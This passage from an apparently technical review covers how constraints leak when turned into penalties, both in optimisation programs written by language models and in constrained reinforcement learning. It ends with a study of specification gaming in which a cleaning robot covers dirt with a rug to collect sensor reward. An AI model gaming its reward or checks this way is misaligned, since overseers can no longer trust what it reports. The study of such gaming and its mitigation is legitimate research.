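A language model can also attach weights to constraints for a different purpose. *Learn to Relax with Large Language Models* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) presents AutoCO, which writes search programs for difficult routing and layout problems. The model gives each constraint an importance between 0 and 1 and a range of factors by which the search may adjust its limit. A factor of 1 keeps the original limit, a smaller one tightens it, and a larger one lets the search violate it. In a drone-delivery example, one strategy uses a factor of 5 for the number of drones and 2 for the battery.

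The relaxation is temporary. It helps because a search under many hard limits may find no valid plan to improve, and looser limits give it a starting point. On a problem of placing eight facilities, a basic search succeeded in at most 52% of runs under the original limits and in 80% with AutoCO's relaxations, slightly more than with relaxations designed by an expert. On a harder layout with two safety zones, AutoCO's strategy succeeded in only 53% of runs.

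A value such as "importance: 0.9" in the output increases the search's incentive to try relaxing that constraint. It could be mistaken for a penalty weight, which would do almost the opposite by discouraging violations. The model is also prompted to consider how each constraint affects the objective and the other constraints, not how much anyone would mind if it were broken.

The final plan's compliance depends on the steps after the relaxed search. AutoCO checks the output for violations and prompts the model to repair a faulty program up to three times. In its delivery benchmarks, however, the objective only penalises lateness and surplus vehicles, so those limits can remain soft in the final plan.

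### Letting the user decide

In *U-Define* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026), users of a planning system write each rule in plain language and mark it as hard or soft themselves, instead of leaving the classification to the model. An earlier version had a slider for numerical strictness, but people struggled to choose a value or to tell what it would do. So even the person who wrote the request may not be able to supply the weight that the language model is missing.

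A language model translates each hard rule into *linear temporal logic*, a formal language for statements about order and time, such as "the permit comes before the building work". The system turns the formula back into plain language so the user can confirm it. Another model drafts three plans and converts them into input for a *model checker*, a program that tests a formula against every state of a plan. For the soft rules, a language model judges the plans, giving one to five stars and an explanation.

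Hard and soft rules in U-Define both differ somewhat from the constraints defined at the start. A hard rule produces a list of violations but doesn't exclude any plans from the search. The system shows the plans with the fewest violations first, so the user may see three plans that all break a rule. A soft rule has no defined penalty, since nothing specifies how many stars a saving is worth. One participant received a five-star plan that broke hard rules and asked how it could deserve that rating.

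The checker also depends on accurate translations. For 36 rules, the formulas were on average 83% similar to a researcher's, measured by how many characters differed. This measure is a rough guide to meaning, because dropping a short condition changes few characters. For instance, the rule that the cook must get a snack during cooking became a formula that accepts a snack at any time. The converted plans scored 97% but also contained errors, such as recording a chopping step as general preparation.

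Twelve people used the system to plan holidays, weddings and dinner parties. They rated it more useful and satisfying than a version without either kind of rule, and they needed fewer corrections. But six were frustrated when the translator mistranslated a hard rule or the checker missed a violation, and they were much less forgiving of these errors than of missed preferences. Six professionals who tried the system on their own work relied mainly on hard rules, many of which couldn't be expressed in temporal logic. For example, temporal logic can't enforce a $3,500 budget because it only handles order, not arithmetic.

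Five of the twelve first entered a wish as a soft constraint, then made it a hard one after seeing a plan that didn't satisfy it well enough.

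## Checking that a hard constraint says what the requirement says

Every plan a solver returns satisfies the hard constraints as written in its input, within numerical tolerances, even if breaking one would improve the objective. This guarantee doesn't cover a requirement that the language model left out when it wrote the input. Omitting a requirement works like giving it a penalty weight of zero, because the optimiser can violate it by any amount without worsening the objective.

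### A missing capacity limit

Suppose a delivery firm has to send out 60 parcels a day. Its own vans can carry 80, at a cost of 2 each, and a courier company will take up to 50, at 3 each. If x parcels go in the vans and y go by courier, the problem is

minimise 2x + 3y subject to x + y ≥ 60, x ≤ 80, y ≤ 50, x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 0

The best plan puts all 60 parcels in the vans and costs 120. Now suppose a language model writes the same problem without x ≤ 80. The solver returns the same plan at the same cost and reports that it is optimal, so a developer who tests the program on that day's data finds nothing wrong. Then demand rises:

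| Parcels | Plan with the limit | Cost | Plan without it | Cost | Parcels over van capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 60 in vans | 120 | 60 in vans | 120 | 0 |
| 80 | 80 in vans | 160 | 80 in vans | 160 | 0 |
| 100 | 80 in vans, 20 by courier | 220 | 100 in vans | 200 | 20 |
| 150 | None exists | – | 150 in vans | 300 | 70 |

At 100 parcels, the faulty model looks better because its plan costs 20 less. At 150, the correct model has no feasible solution because the firm can't deliver everything, while the faulty one returns an "optimal" plan that loads the vans with almost twice what they can hold.

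The exactness theorem, under which a penalty weight only has to reach the multiplier, explains why the first test did not reveal the missing limit. Leaving the van limit out is the same as giving it a penalty weight of zero. With 60 parcels the vans have room to spare, so the multiplier is zero and a weight of zero is sufficient. With 100 parcels, one more space in the vans would replace a courier delivery and save 1, so the multiplier is 1 and a weight of zero leaks. If the model included the limit as a penalty with too small a weight, raising the weight above 1 would fix the leak, but here the limit is missing from the model, so there is no weight to raise.

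### How often a program runs and is wrong

In *Right Answers, Costly Models*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) had eleven general-purpose language models write Gurobi programs for 561 problems with verified answers. Of the 6,171 programs, 4,602 finished with the status "optimal", and 338 of those (7.3%) returned the wrong optimal value. The rate ranged from 10 in 522 for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 56 in 369 for Qwen 3 32B. Five models fine-tuned for optimisation returned wrong values in 166 of their 458 "optimal" results (36.2%).

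The errors also clustered by type of problem. Five of the problems call for column generation, a technique that adds variables while the solver is running. The eleven models made 55 attempts at these five. Of those attempts, 41 ended with an "optimal" status, but only 15 of those had the right value.

These figures are not leak rates, because a wrong value can also come from a mistake in the objective or the data handling, and a wrong constraint may be too strict instead of too loose. The check also misses faulty programs that happen to return the right value. Like SoftOR, this benchmark scores each program on one set of data, so the delivery program without its van limit would pass if that data came from a day with 60 parcels.

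The gap can be much wider on problems that combine several interacting parts. Lian and colleagues found a gap of up to ninety percentage points between the share of programs with a feasible solution and the share that were correct (*ReLoop*, 2026, cited in Li and Hai, *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models*, 2026). At ninety points, at least nine in ten of the programs with a feasible solution are wrong.

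In *FrontierOR*, Kong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) checked the plans as well as their values. They took 180 problems from operations research journals and wrote a checker for each, a program that tests a plan against every hard constraint. The language models had no access to these checkers. Claude Fable 5 wrote programs that ran on a small example for 99% of the problems, but the programs returned feasible plans for only 69% of the large examples. For Llama 4 Maverick, the figures were 81% and 9%. Some of these programs ran out of time or used a search method that never found a feasible plan, so wrong constraints explain only part of the shortfall.

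When Kong and colleagues labelled the errors in failed programs, constraint errors made up 39.1% of the labels for Claude Opus 4.6 and between 34.8% and 45.7% for Grok-4.20, Qwen3-Coder-Plus and Llama 4 Maverick. Ordinary programming mistakes were the largest category for Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Because these are shares of all error labels, they don't show how many programs contained a wrong constraint.

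### Constraints that are too loose or too tight

Many of the mistakes are small. In one FrontierOR problem, the task is to schedule power generators that all start switched off, with a limit on how much each can produce when it starts up. Qwen3.8-Max wrote code that compares each period with the one before it. The data has no period before the first, so the code skipped the first period, and in the resulting schedule a generator produced 166.88 units when its start-up limit was 140.

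DeepSeek-R1 created a penalty whose weight really was zero. In its program for another problem, three quantities together have to cover a possible loss:

r + s + w ≥ loss

The objective penalises r and w but not s, so the solver can put the whole loss into s without worsening the objective. The program reported an objective of −9,274, where lower is better, but the checker calculated −8,386 for the same decisions.

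A single wrong symbol can have the same effect. Suppose every parcel must go in exactly one van, but the code requires "at most one". The cheapest plan then leaves every parcel at the depot. Requiring "at least one" instead would usually do no harm, because putting a parcel in a second van doesn't lower the cost. So whether a weakened rule leaks depends on whether breaking the original requirement improves the objective. Li and colleagues mention OptArgus, a system of language-model agents that looks for inconsistencies between the problem description, the mathematical formulation and the code.

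Other errors make a constraint too strict. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a routing program with two conditions for any pair of customers that a van visits in succession. One puts the first customer earlier in the route, and the other puts the second earlier. They can't both hold, so the solver never sends a van directly from one customer to another. Its plan cost 2,481, compared with 1,396 for the reference solution. A mistake like this wastes money but doesn't let the optimiser break the requirement.

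### Comparing the formulation with the code

Language models often write out the mathematics before the code, so one can be checked against the other. *ORSMT* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) does this with a logic solver, which searches for a plan that the mathematics permits and the code forbids, or the reverse. If it finds none, the mathematics and the code permit the same plans for that set of data.

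In the delivery example, suppose the mathematics includes x ≤ 80 and the code doesn't. The logic solver can then find a plan with 90 parcels in the vans, which only the code permits. It can do this even on the day with 60 parcels, because it searches all the permitted plans, not just the cheapest.

Zhang and colleagues applied the method to 18,204 outputs from six sizes of Qwen2.5, a model family from 2024. The mathematics and code matched in 7,867 outputs and differed in 1,905. Most of the others lacked usable mathematics or working code. In 951 pairs that the logic solver could compare in full, the code more often added a constraint that was not in the mathematics (546 cases) than omitted one that was (415 cases).

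However, the mathematics may not match the original description. If the language model leaves the van limit out of both versions, they will still match each other. ORSMT can also test a model against rules taken from the description, but those rules must first be translated into logic, and that translation can leave out the same limit.

### Testing a model by changing its data

Li and Hai look for faults without knowing the right answer. They rely on the fact that each number in a problem description has a role, such as a capacity, a requirement or a cost, and that the role limits how the best value can respond when the number changes. The procedure has four steps:

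1. List the numbers and their roles. In the delivery problem, 80 and 50 are capacities, 60 is a requirement, and 2 and 3 are costs.
2. Solve the model with the original numbers.
3. Change one or more of the numbers and solve it again.
4. Compare the two results with what optimisation theory requires. If no correct model could respond that way, the model is faulty.

**Direction tests** check that raising a capacity doesn't raise the minimum cost. In a correct model it can't, because a higher capacity allows more plans and rules out none. Suppose the code says x ≥ 80 instead of x ≤ 80. The solver then sends 80 parcels by van to meet a demand of 60, at a cost of 160. Raising the supposed capacity to 90 raises the cost to 180, which proves the model is wrong.

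**Curvature tests** come from duality, the theory behind Lagrange multipliers. Loosening a limit in a linear problem never lowers the minimum cost by more than the multiplier predicts, so the cost can only curve upwards as the limit changes. The minimum cost halfway between two limits therefore can't exceed the average of the costs at those limits. The correct delivery model passes, since its cost at 80 parcels is 160, and its costs at 60 and 100 parcels are 120 and 220, which average 170.

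**Crush tests** set a capacity to zero, or a requirement to a huge number, so that a correct model must have no solution. If the vans can carry nothing, the courier can take only 50 of the 60 parcels. The model without the van limit still puts all 60 in the vans, so changing the capacity reveals an omission that was not visible with the rest of the data the same.

In other tests, Li and Hai make an option so expensive that the solver must drop it, or swap all the numbers belonging to two interchangeable options.

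ReLoop also varies the data, but it relies on a threshold. As Li and Hai describe it, the method cuts a capacity to a thousandth of its value and flags the model if the best value changes by less than 5%. This would find the missing van limit, since changing a number that the model doesn't use has no effect. It would also flag the correct model, because the firm doesn't use the courier with 60 parcels, so cutting the courier's capacity has no effect either. Li and Hai prove that every threshold above zero flags some correct models and that a threshold of zero flags nothing.

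Their crush test doesn't raise this false alarm. The correct model still has a solution when the courier's capacity is zero, so the test doesn't apply to that limit, but somebody has to know that the solution exists.

### What the tests detect

Li and Hai began with 326 correct models of textbook problems and introduced one error at a time. They ran their tests with a reference, meaning a correct formulation that shows which crush tests apply, and again without one. For comparison, they also built their own version of ReLoop's threshold test. The table shows the share of models that each method flagged:

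| Model | With a reference | Without a reference | Threshold test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.0% | 0.0% | 54.9% |
| Constraint reversed | 73.3% | 49.6% | 63.6% |
| Constraint omitted | 42.9% | 0.0% | 86.8% |
| Two limits swapped | 41.4% | 16.5% | 62.9% |
| Cost term dropped | 44.2% | 19.9% | 89.8% |
| Minimise and maximise confused | 100.0% | 100.0% | 56.4% |

With a reference, the tests caught 56.1% of the errors across these five kinds. The threshold test caught more omitted constraints, swapped limits and dropped cost terms, but it flagged more than half of the correct models, so its flags are weak evidence of a fault.

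Zhang and colleagues report very different figures for ReLoop. It flagged only 9.5% of the outputs whose mathematics and code differed, and 0.4% of those that matched. They used ReLoop's execution check instead of the threshold test and counted a different kind of fault, so the two sets of results don't contradict each other.

The row for omitted constraints matters most for leaks. In 42% of these cases, the faulty model still returned the correct optimal value on the original data, just as the delivery model did. The tests caught all 270 omissions where the reference showed that a crush test applied, but none without a reference. The tester needs a model with both the van limit and the courier limit to know that the delivery problem has no solution when the vans carry nothing. The generated model can't be used for this because it lacks the limit that would reveal the fault. Someone who already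 had a correct formulation would have little reason to generate another.

The rate of 0.0% for correct models also depends on knowing the right role for every number, which in ordinary use a language model has to work out from the description. When Li and Hai had the small model Qwen2.5-7B work out the roles and write the programs, the tests flagged 155 of the 562 programs that had the right optimal value. A language model reviewed those 155, with people auditing part of its work, and found that 119 were faithful to the description. Every flagged program did disagree with the list of roles, but in those 119 cases the list was wrong.

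Of the other 36 flagged programs, 31 had some other structural fault and five had the kind of fault that the flag indicated. One of the five treated a capacity as a minimum and got the right value only because the best plan used the full capacity. The number of flags fell from 155 to 13 when tests were skipped for numbers whose assigned role didn't fit how the program used them. The share of wrong programs that the tests caught also fell, from 27.6% to 15.9%.

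### What the tests cannot detect

Li and Hai prove that tests of this kind cannot detect some errors. One such error, doubling the whole objective, is harmless because the best plan stays the same. This holds only if the model also doubles any penalties.

An error in a single number can do more damage. Suppose the code multiplies the van capacity by ten, so 80 becomes 800. Raising the capacity still can't raise the cost, and a capacity of zero is still zero. Without a reference, no test that varies one number at a time can detect the mistake.

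Swapping two options can sometimes reveal the error. With 100 parcels, the faulty model puts everything in the vans at a cost of 200. If the vans and the courier exchange their costs and capacities, the correct model's cost stays at 220, because only the names have changed, but the faulty model's cost rises from 200 to 220. In the experiments, the tests caught 38.8% of the mistakes that multiplied a number by ten, nearly all of them by swapping options.

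The most important blind spot is a constraint that never binds during the tests. Li and Hai prove this for superfluous constraints added by a language model. If such a constraint is inactive at every tested setting, the optimisation model gives the same results as one without it. The same reasoning applies to a missing limit that would have made no difference at those settings. Testing more settings can expose more errors, but a finite set of tests will always leave some values untried.

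Tests can also miss an error in a limit when the limit should bind. Suppose the courier company accepts any number of parcels. The correct delivery model then has a solution whatever the van capacity or demand, so no crush test applies, even with a reference. Raising demand from 60 to 100 is enough to make the van limit matter, but the faulty model's cost rises from 120 to 200, as it should in direction, and the model also passes the curvature test. Only comparison with a correct model would reveal that the cost should have been 220.

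Li and Hai give a larger example, in which a bakery chain decides which of three depots to operate. The correct plan costs $2,760 a week and uses two depots, Brook and Carle. Deleting the constraint that lets Brook ship only if the chain pays to operate it lowers the cost to $2,150, and no test fails. The difference of $610 is Brook's weekly operating cost, so under the faulty plan the chain ships from Brook without paying to operate it.

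Asking another language model to review the formulation finds more errors than the tests do, but it gives no proof. Li and Hai showed DeepSeek-V4-Flash 132 faulty formulations and 60 correct ones, asked it about each five times and took the majority verdict. It caught 93.2% of the faulty formulations and wrongly rejected 11.7% of the correct ones, while the tests caught 47.7% and wrongly rejected none. The errors in 24 of the faulty formulations were harmless or undetectable by design. Together, the two methods caught 106 of the other 108. The tests found only one that the language model had missed, but they gave a proof for 63 of the 106.

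## Turning a requirement into a penalty in reinforcement learning

A solver receives constraints as formulas and searches for a plan that satisfies them. Reinforcement learning usually expresses a requirement as a penalty in the reward given to the learning program, called the *agent*.

### Rewards, costs and limits

The standard model of such a task is a *Markov decision process*. At each step the agent is in a state s and chooses an action a. The environment pays a reward r(s, a) and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on s and a. The agent's *policy*, π, gives the probability of each action in each state. An *episode* is one run of the task from start to finish. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected *return*:

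J_r(π) = the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here γ is the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

A *constrained Markov decision process* (CMDP) adds a cost c(s, a) to each step and a limit d on its expected total, J_c(π), which follows the same formula:

maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

For a delivery robot, the reward might be the number of parcels delivered, and the cost might be the number of steps spent on the road instead of the pavement. A problem can have several costs, each with its own limit.

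Many programmers skip the limit and subtract a fixed penalty from the reward at every step, so that the agent receives r − w·c. It then maximises

J_r(π) − w·J_c(π)

The limit d no longer appears, as in the code that Ramirez and colleagues criticised. An absolute-value penalty would count only the excess:

J_r(π) − w·max(0, J_c(π) − d)

If the limit d is zero and costs are never negative, the two formulas are the same, because any positive cost is a violation. For any other limit, they can lead to very different policies.

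### How discounting shrinks a penalty

Suppose the robot can skip a recharge, which saves time worth 5 now but leaves it stranded 20 steps later. With a discount factor of 0.9, a penalty 20 steps away counts for only 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, of its full size when the robot decides. The penalty must therefore exceed 5/0.9²⁰, or about 41, to make skipping unattractive. With a penalty of 40, the robot still skips the recharge, even though the penalty is eight times the gain.

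| Steps until the penalty | Penalty needed at γ = 0.9 | Penalty needed at γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8.5 | 5.3 |
| 20 | 41 | 6.1 |
| 50 | 970 | 8.3 |
| 100 | 188,000 | 13.7 |

The agent may also be able to lengthen the delay. A penalty of 50 is enough at 20 steps, but if the robot learns to drive slowly and break down at step 30 instead, the penalty has to exceed 118. A better-trained agent can therefore find a leak that a less well-trained one missed under the same reward function.

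One remedy is to move the penalty closer to the decision, for example by charging the robot as soon as its battery is too low to reach a charger. Another is to cancel the discount. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (Jiang, Mai and colleagues, 2023) divides a penalty at step t by γᵗ, so that it counts in full whenever it occurs. The penalties can become too large to handle easily, since at γ = 0.9 a penalty at step 200 has to be 1.4 billion times its nominal size.

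### Searching for the weights

Even when a penalty immediately follows a violation, good penalty weights can be hard to find. Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2022) measured this difficulty in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, in work at the games company Ubisoft. Their agent is a game character that has to reach a target. On the way, it should look at a marker 90% of the time, keep out of lava 99% of the time and stay above a minimum energy level 99% of the time. Each time step the agent breaks a rule, its reward falls by that rule's weight.

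They tried seven values for each weight, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward, and trained one agent for 3 million steps with every combination:

| Rules | Agents trained | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Marker | 7 | All complied, and many also did well at the task |
| Marker and lava | 49 | 2 complied and did well |
| Marker, lava and energy | 343 | None complied and did well |

The two successful pairs of weights were 0.1 with 2 and 0.25 with 1, while 0.1 with 1 and 0.25 with 2 both failed. So whether one weight works can depend on the value of the other, although chance may explain some of the failures, since each pair had only one training run.

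The demonstration used 2022 algorithms and a coarse grid of seven values per weight, so suitable weights for three rules may well exist between the points. It still shows how quickly the search grows as rules are added. The 343 runs used more than a billion steps of experience and produced no usable agent.

### Letting the weights adjust

In Roy and colleagues' alternative, the designer sets limits instead of weights. Each rule has a cost of 1 on steps where the agent breaks it and 0 otherwise, so the average cost is the share of steps on which the agent breaks the rule. A limit such as "at most 1% of steps in lava" can then go directly into the CMDP. Every 2,000 steps, the program adjusts each rule's multiplier according to how far the measured share is from the limit.

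With one rule at a time, this method worked for all five rules tested. Two problems appeared in harder settings. The first was a rule that the agent couldn't satisfy. When the rule was never to touch the ground, the multiplier kept growing and training collapsed. Training did not recover after the rule was replaced with a feasible one. Scaling the multipliers and the weight on the main reward so that they always add up to one fixed this problem.

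The other problem was that an agent trained with all five rules together learned to obey them but stopped trying to reach the target. Roy and colleagues therefore added a constraint that the agent should reach the target in 99% of episodes. For as long as the agent fell short, this constraint's multiplier raised the weight on the main reward. Over five training runs of 10 million steps each, agents trained this way satisfied all five rules on average and reached the target. In a much larger game world, an agent learned the task with four rules in 50 million steps.

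The comparison with the grid search isn't quite fair, because the grid-search agents trained for 3 million steps and had no constraint on success. But the designer could set the limits before training, when nobody could have known the right weights.

Multipliers can still interfere with each other inside the training algorithm. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) applies the same approach to GRPO, a common method for fine-tuning language models. GRPO samples several answers to one prompt and divides their scores by the group's standard deviation. If the program adds the reward and the weighted costs before this division, changing one multiplier changes the effect of all the others.

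Suppose the reward has a standard deviation of 1 within the group, costs A and B each have one of 0.5, and the three vary independently. With all weights at 1, the sum has a standard deviation of 1.22, so B has an effective weight of 0.5/1.22, or 0.41. If the multiplier for A rises to 4, the standard deviation of the sum becomes 2.29 and B's effective weight drops to 0.22, even though B's multiplier hasn't changed. Girgis and colleagues rescale the reward and each cost separately before applying the weights. This helped agents keep to their limits in a gridworld, a driving benchmark and a set of mathematics problems. They acknowledge that the method no longer optimises exactly the original weighted sum.

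A multiplier also reacts late. It is still small when the agent first breaks a limit, and still large after the agent has returned within it, so the cost tends to swing around the limit. Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, add a correction that acts immediately. While the expected cost exceeds the limit, the effective multiplier is

λ + α·(excess cost)/(steepness)²

The steepness is the rate at which the cost changes as training adjusts the policy. If the excess is 10, the policy has to move one unit when each unit of adjustment removes 10, but ten units when each removes only 1. Dividing by the square of the steepness scales the correction to the distance the policy has to move, and α sets what fraction of the excess to remove at once. The correction is zero when the agent meets the limit, so it doesn't change which policies solve the constrained problem.

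Belouadah and colleagues compared CSPO with eleven other methods on nine simulated robot tasks, with an average cost limit of 25 per episode. CSPO's average cost was below the limit on all nine. In PointGoal, where a robot has to reach targets without entering hazards, CSPO earned a reward of 23.8 at an average cost of 23.7, while an augmented Lagrangian method earned 23.1 at an average cost of 24.3. On HalfCheetah, a running task with a speed limit, CSPO earned 2,008, while FOCOPS earned 2,871 and also stayed within the cost limit.

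The results for IPO are perhaps the most surprising, because it uses a logarithmic barrier but its average cost exceeded 25 on eight of the nine tasks. A barrier needs a strictly feasible start and a check on every step. However, an untrained policy may break the limit from the beginning, and the program can only estimate the expected cost from a sample of episodes.

### When a finite penalty is enough

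Two theoretical results support using penalties in reinforcement learning, but they concern different penalties. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, penalise only the amount by which a policy's expected cost exceeds the limit. They prove that if the penalty weight is at least as large as the largest Lagrange multiplier, the penalised problem for each policy update has the same solutions as the constrained one. This is essentially the exactness theorem applied to policies. *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) gives a version of the theorem for convex problems that requires a strictly larger weight, which rules out ties.

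A weight that is too large causes problems here too. The algorithm, P3O, has to evaluate a new policy using episodes that the old one produced. Zhang and colleagues show that the worst-case error from doing this grows in proportion to the weight. P3O therefore raises the weight gradually and ends each update before the new policy differs too much from the old one.

The second result concerns the ordinary fixed penalty in the reward. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) is about agents that must never enter certain failure states. Some states are not failures but lead to one whatever the agent does. For example, a robot that has just rolled off a shelf is still intact, but it can no longer avoid hitting the floor. The *viability kernel* is the set of states from which the agent can avoid failure for ever.

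Massiani and colleagues assume that actions have predictable results and that every doomed state leads to failure within T steps. They prove that any penalty above some finite threshold then keeps every optimal policy inside the viability kernel, and that these policies are also the best of all safe ones. Apart from a small correction for the step on which the agent leaves the kernel, a sufficient penalty is

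(the most the agent can collect before failing − the least that the best safe policy can earn) / γᵀ

Dividing by γᵀ is the same discounting calculation as before. In their shelf example, the robot loses 1 per unit of time until it reaches the far end of the shelf and gains 1 per unit of time while it falls. With a short planning horizon, a penalty of 4.4 keeps the robot on the shelf if the fall takes one unit of time, but a fall of five units requires a penalty of 295.

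The threshold also depends on the rest of the reward, even when the safety rule stays the same. Massiani and colleagues simulated a satellite that should settle at a certain height without crashing or drifting out of radio range. When the reward was 1 at the exact target state and zero elsewhere, any positive penalty was enough. When they rewarded the satellite for being near the right height at any speed, a kind of hint programmers often add, the penalty had to be 111. With a reward that instead discouraged high speeds and use of the thruster, it had to be at least 136.

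### A requirement that no fixed weights can enforce

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives a small problem in which every choice of weights fails. A robot patrols a hall and two rooms, A and B. From the hall it must go to A or B at the next step. From either room it can stay or return to the hall. It should spend at least a third of its time in each room, and otherwise as much time as possible in the hall.

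The solution is easy to find by hand. If the robot chooses between its two options with equal probability, it spends a third of its time in each place. More time in the hall would leave less than two thirds for the rooms, so this is the best it can do.

Now try to produce that behaviour with a fixed reward. The robot earns 1 for each step in the hall, and one weight for each step in A and another for each step in B:

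| Weights for A and B | What earns the most | Share of time in hall, A and B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.9 | Return to the hall whenever possible | 50% in the hall, 50% divided between A and B |
| 0.9 and 0.8 | Alternate between the hall and A | 50%, 50%, 0% |
| 1.1 and 0.9 | Stay in A | 0%, 100%, 0% |
| 1.1 and 1.1 | Stay in one of the rooms | 100% in A or 100% in B |
| 1 and 1 | Anything | Any split the building allows |

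If exactly one weight is 1, the robot still neglects a room. The required policy earns the maximum reward only if both weights are 1. Every other policy then earns it too, including one that stays in A for ever, so maximising the reward does not favour the required policy.

Tuning doesn't help because a fixed reward always has at least one optimal policy that is deterministic. Such a policy makes the same choice every time it is in the hall, so it never visits both rooms. The solution of a CMDP may need to choose randomly between actions, but under a fixed reward a random choice is optimal only if those actions are equally good.

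This is consistent with Zhang and colleagues, whose penalty acts on the policy's overall shortfall. Suppose the robot loses μ times the amount by which its share of time in A or B falls below a third. If it raises its share in the hall from a third to a half, it gains 1/6, but the two shortfalls add up to at least 1/6, so it loses at least μ/6. Any μ above 1 therefore makes the equal split the best policy. An ordinary reward can't express this penalty, because whether another step in A reduces the penalty depends on how much time the robot spends there in total.

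This also does not contradict Massiani and colleagues, whose limit is zero. In their own example of a nonzero limit, an agent can take a rewarding action that leads to failure, and the limit allows this with a probability of up to 10%. The agent always takes the action if the penalty is below 10, never takes it if the penalty is above 10, and has no preference at exactly 10. Any penalty above 10 is therefore right if the requirement is "never", but if the requirement is "at most 10% of the time", such a penalty is safe but gives up reward the agent could have earned within the limit.

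The patrol problem is harder because its two requirements compete, so raising the weights doesn't even produce a safe policy. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues solve it by including the multipliers in what the agent observes and continuing to update them after training. When the robot has neglected A, the multiplier for A rises and the robot goes there, then switches to B when B has fallen behind. None of the policies it uses meets the requirement on its own, but the average over time does. In a larger test with four regions, the robot had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in them, and it met these minimums in all 100 runs.

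The same switching can occur while an ordinary multiplier method is training. If an engineer stops the training and saves the current policy, that policy may never visit B, even though the training log shows perfect average compliance.

### Limits on average and limits in every episode

A CMDP limits the expected cost, which is an average over episodes. Suppose the cost measures damage to a delivery robot, from 0 for none to 1 for a wreck, and the limit is 0.1. A robot that picks up light scratches worth 0.1 on every trip meets the limit. So does one that makes nine perfect trips and is wrecked on the tenth. Because their expected costs are equal, a fixed penalty or a multiplier penalises both robots equally. If the owner meant that the robot must never be wrecked, the second policy is a leak, even though it meets the stated limit exactly.

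A limit on the average cost still restricts how often single episodes can go badly wrong. If costs can't be negative and average at most 0.1, at most one trip in ten can end in a wreck. To guarantee at most one wreck in a thousand trips this way, the owner would have to lower the limit to 0.001, which would also rule out most of the harmless scratches.

Guarantees about learning can be easy to misread as guarantees about every episode. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, with high probability, every policy its method runs will meet the limit on expected cost. The high probability refers to the learning process, and a single episode may still exceed the limit.

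In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) measured how far the worst episodes can exceed a limit on average cost. They trained five standard algorithms on navigation tasks with a limit of 25 and ran each trained policy for 100 episodes. For each policy, the ten worst episodes had an average cost between 4.4 and 18.2 times the limit. Most of the policies also had an overall average above the limit, so these figures overstate how much an average within the limit can hide. The clearest example is the CPO algorithm on the PointGoal1 task. Its average cost was 19, within the limit, but its ten worst episodes averaged 139 and accounted for almost three quarters of the total cost.

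Results also depend heavily on the training set-up. PPO-Lagrangian, a standard multiplier method, had an average cost of 55 in PointGoal1 in these tests, but Belouadah and colleagues measured only 22 in PointGoal. They did not report the worst episodes.

Tetteh and Fleming then tried to bring the worst tenth within the limit. On tasks with many hazards, they tested four kinds of stricter constraint in 38 training runs. As the constraints tightened, the agents stopped earning reward, while the worst tenth stayed above about 130. On the two running tasks with the worst initial results, several methods, including ordinary multipliers trained with a lower average limit, brought the worst tenth within the limit without losing much reward. This is probably because a runner can often be fast and safe in the same episode, while in the tasks with many hazards, safe episodes were either rare or earned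 little reward.

To keep each episode within the limit, an agent needs to know how much cost it has already accumulated, because an action that is fine at the start may push the total over the limit later. Jiang and colleagues add this running total to the state. When an episode exceeds the limit, the agent loses λ times the whole cost of that episode.

Suppose the limit is 25 and the best unrestricted policy earns 10 more than the best policy that never exceeds it. Each violating episode loses at least 25λ. Violations can't raise the average reward by more than 10, so the agent will exceed the limit in at most 10/(25λ) of episodes, which is 10% for λ = 4 and 1% for λ = 40. For a limit that must hold in every episode, the theorem in *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning* uses an infinite λ.

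A finite penalty is enough in Massiani and colleagues' setting because an agent that leaves the safe states is certain to fail. When outcomes are random, the necessary penalty depends on the smallest risk the agent can take. If a shortcut adds 5 to the agent's reward but leads to a crash once in 10,000 attempts, the penalty for a crash has to exceed 50,000, even without discounting.

Very large penalties are also hard to learn from. *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that Jiang and colleagues' method applies the cost of the whole episode so far at the single step that crosses the limit, so the agent's estimate of future reward has to reproduce a sudden jump. One of the four approaches that failed on the crowded tasks also gave the agent its remaining budget, but penalised exceeding it differently.

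### A robot that hides the dirt

In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, Osei (2026) tests a fixed penalty against an unfaithful formula. A robot moves around a 25-cell grid with dirt in four cells. It can carry dirt to a bin, one load at a time, or cover it with a rug. A simple sensor counts the cells that don't look dirty, and the reward is the increase in that count. The robot therefore gets a reward of 1 for either picking up a load or covering dirt, and nothing more for delivering the load to the bin.

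An agent trained on this reward covered two cells and delivered nothing. Osei then subtracted 2 from the reward each time the robot covered dirt, and 2 if it was still carrying a load at the end of the 40-step episode. The new agent covered nothing and delivered two of the four loads. But the second agent also trained for 800 episodes instead of 500, and half of each training batch came from demonstrations of honest cleaning. In an earlier version, the program gradually overwrote these demonstrations, and the agent drifted back towards its old behaviour despite the penalty. The test used only one grid layout.

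Osei proves that in every episode

sensor gain = loads delivered + penalised events

because the robot either delivers a load, covers it or is still holding it at the end. For the second agent, the totals are 3 = 2 + 1. Since it covered nothing, the one penalised event must be a load that it picked up and never delivered, although Osei describes the policy as free of such abandonment.

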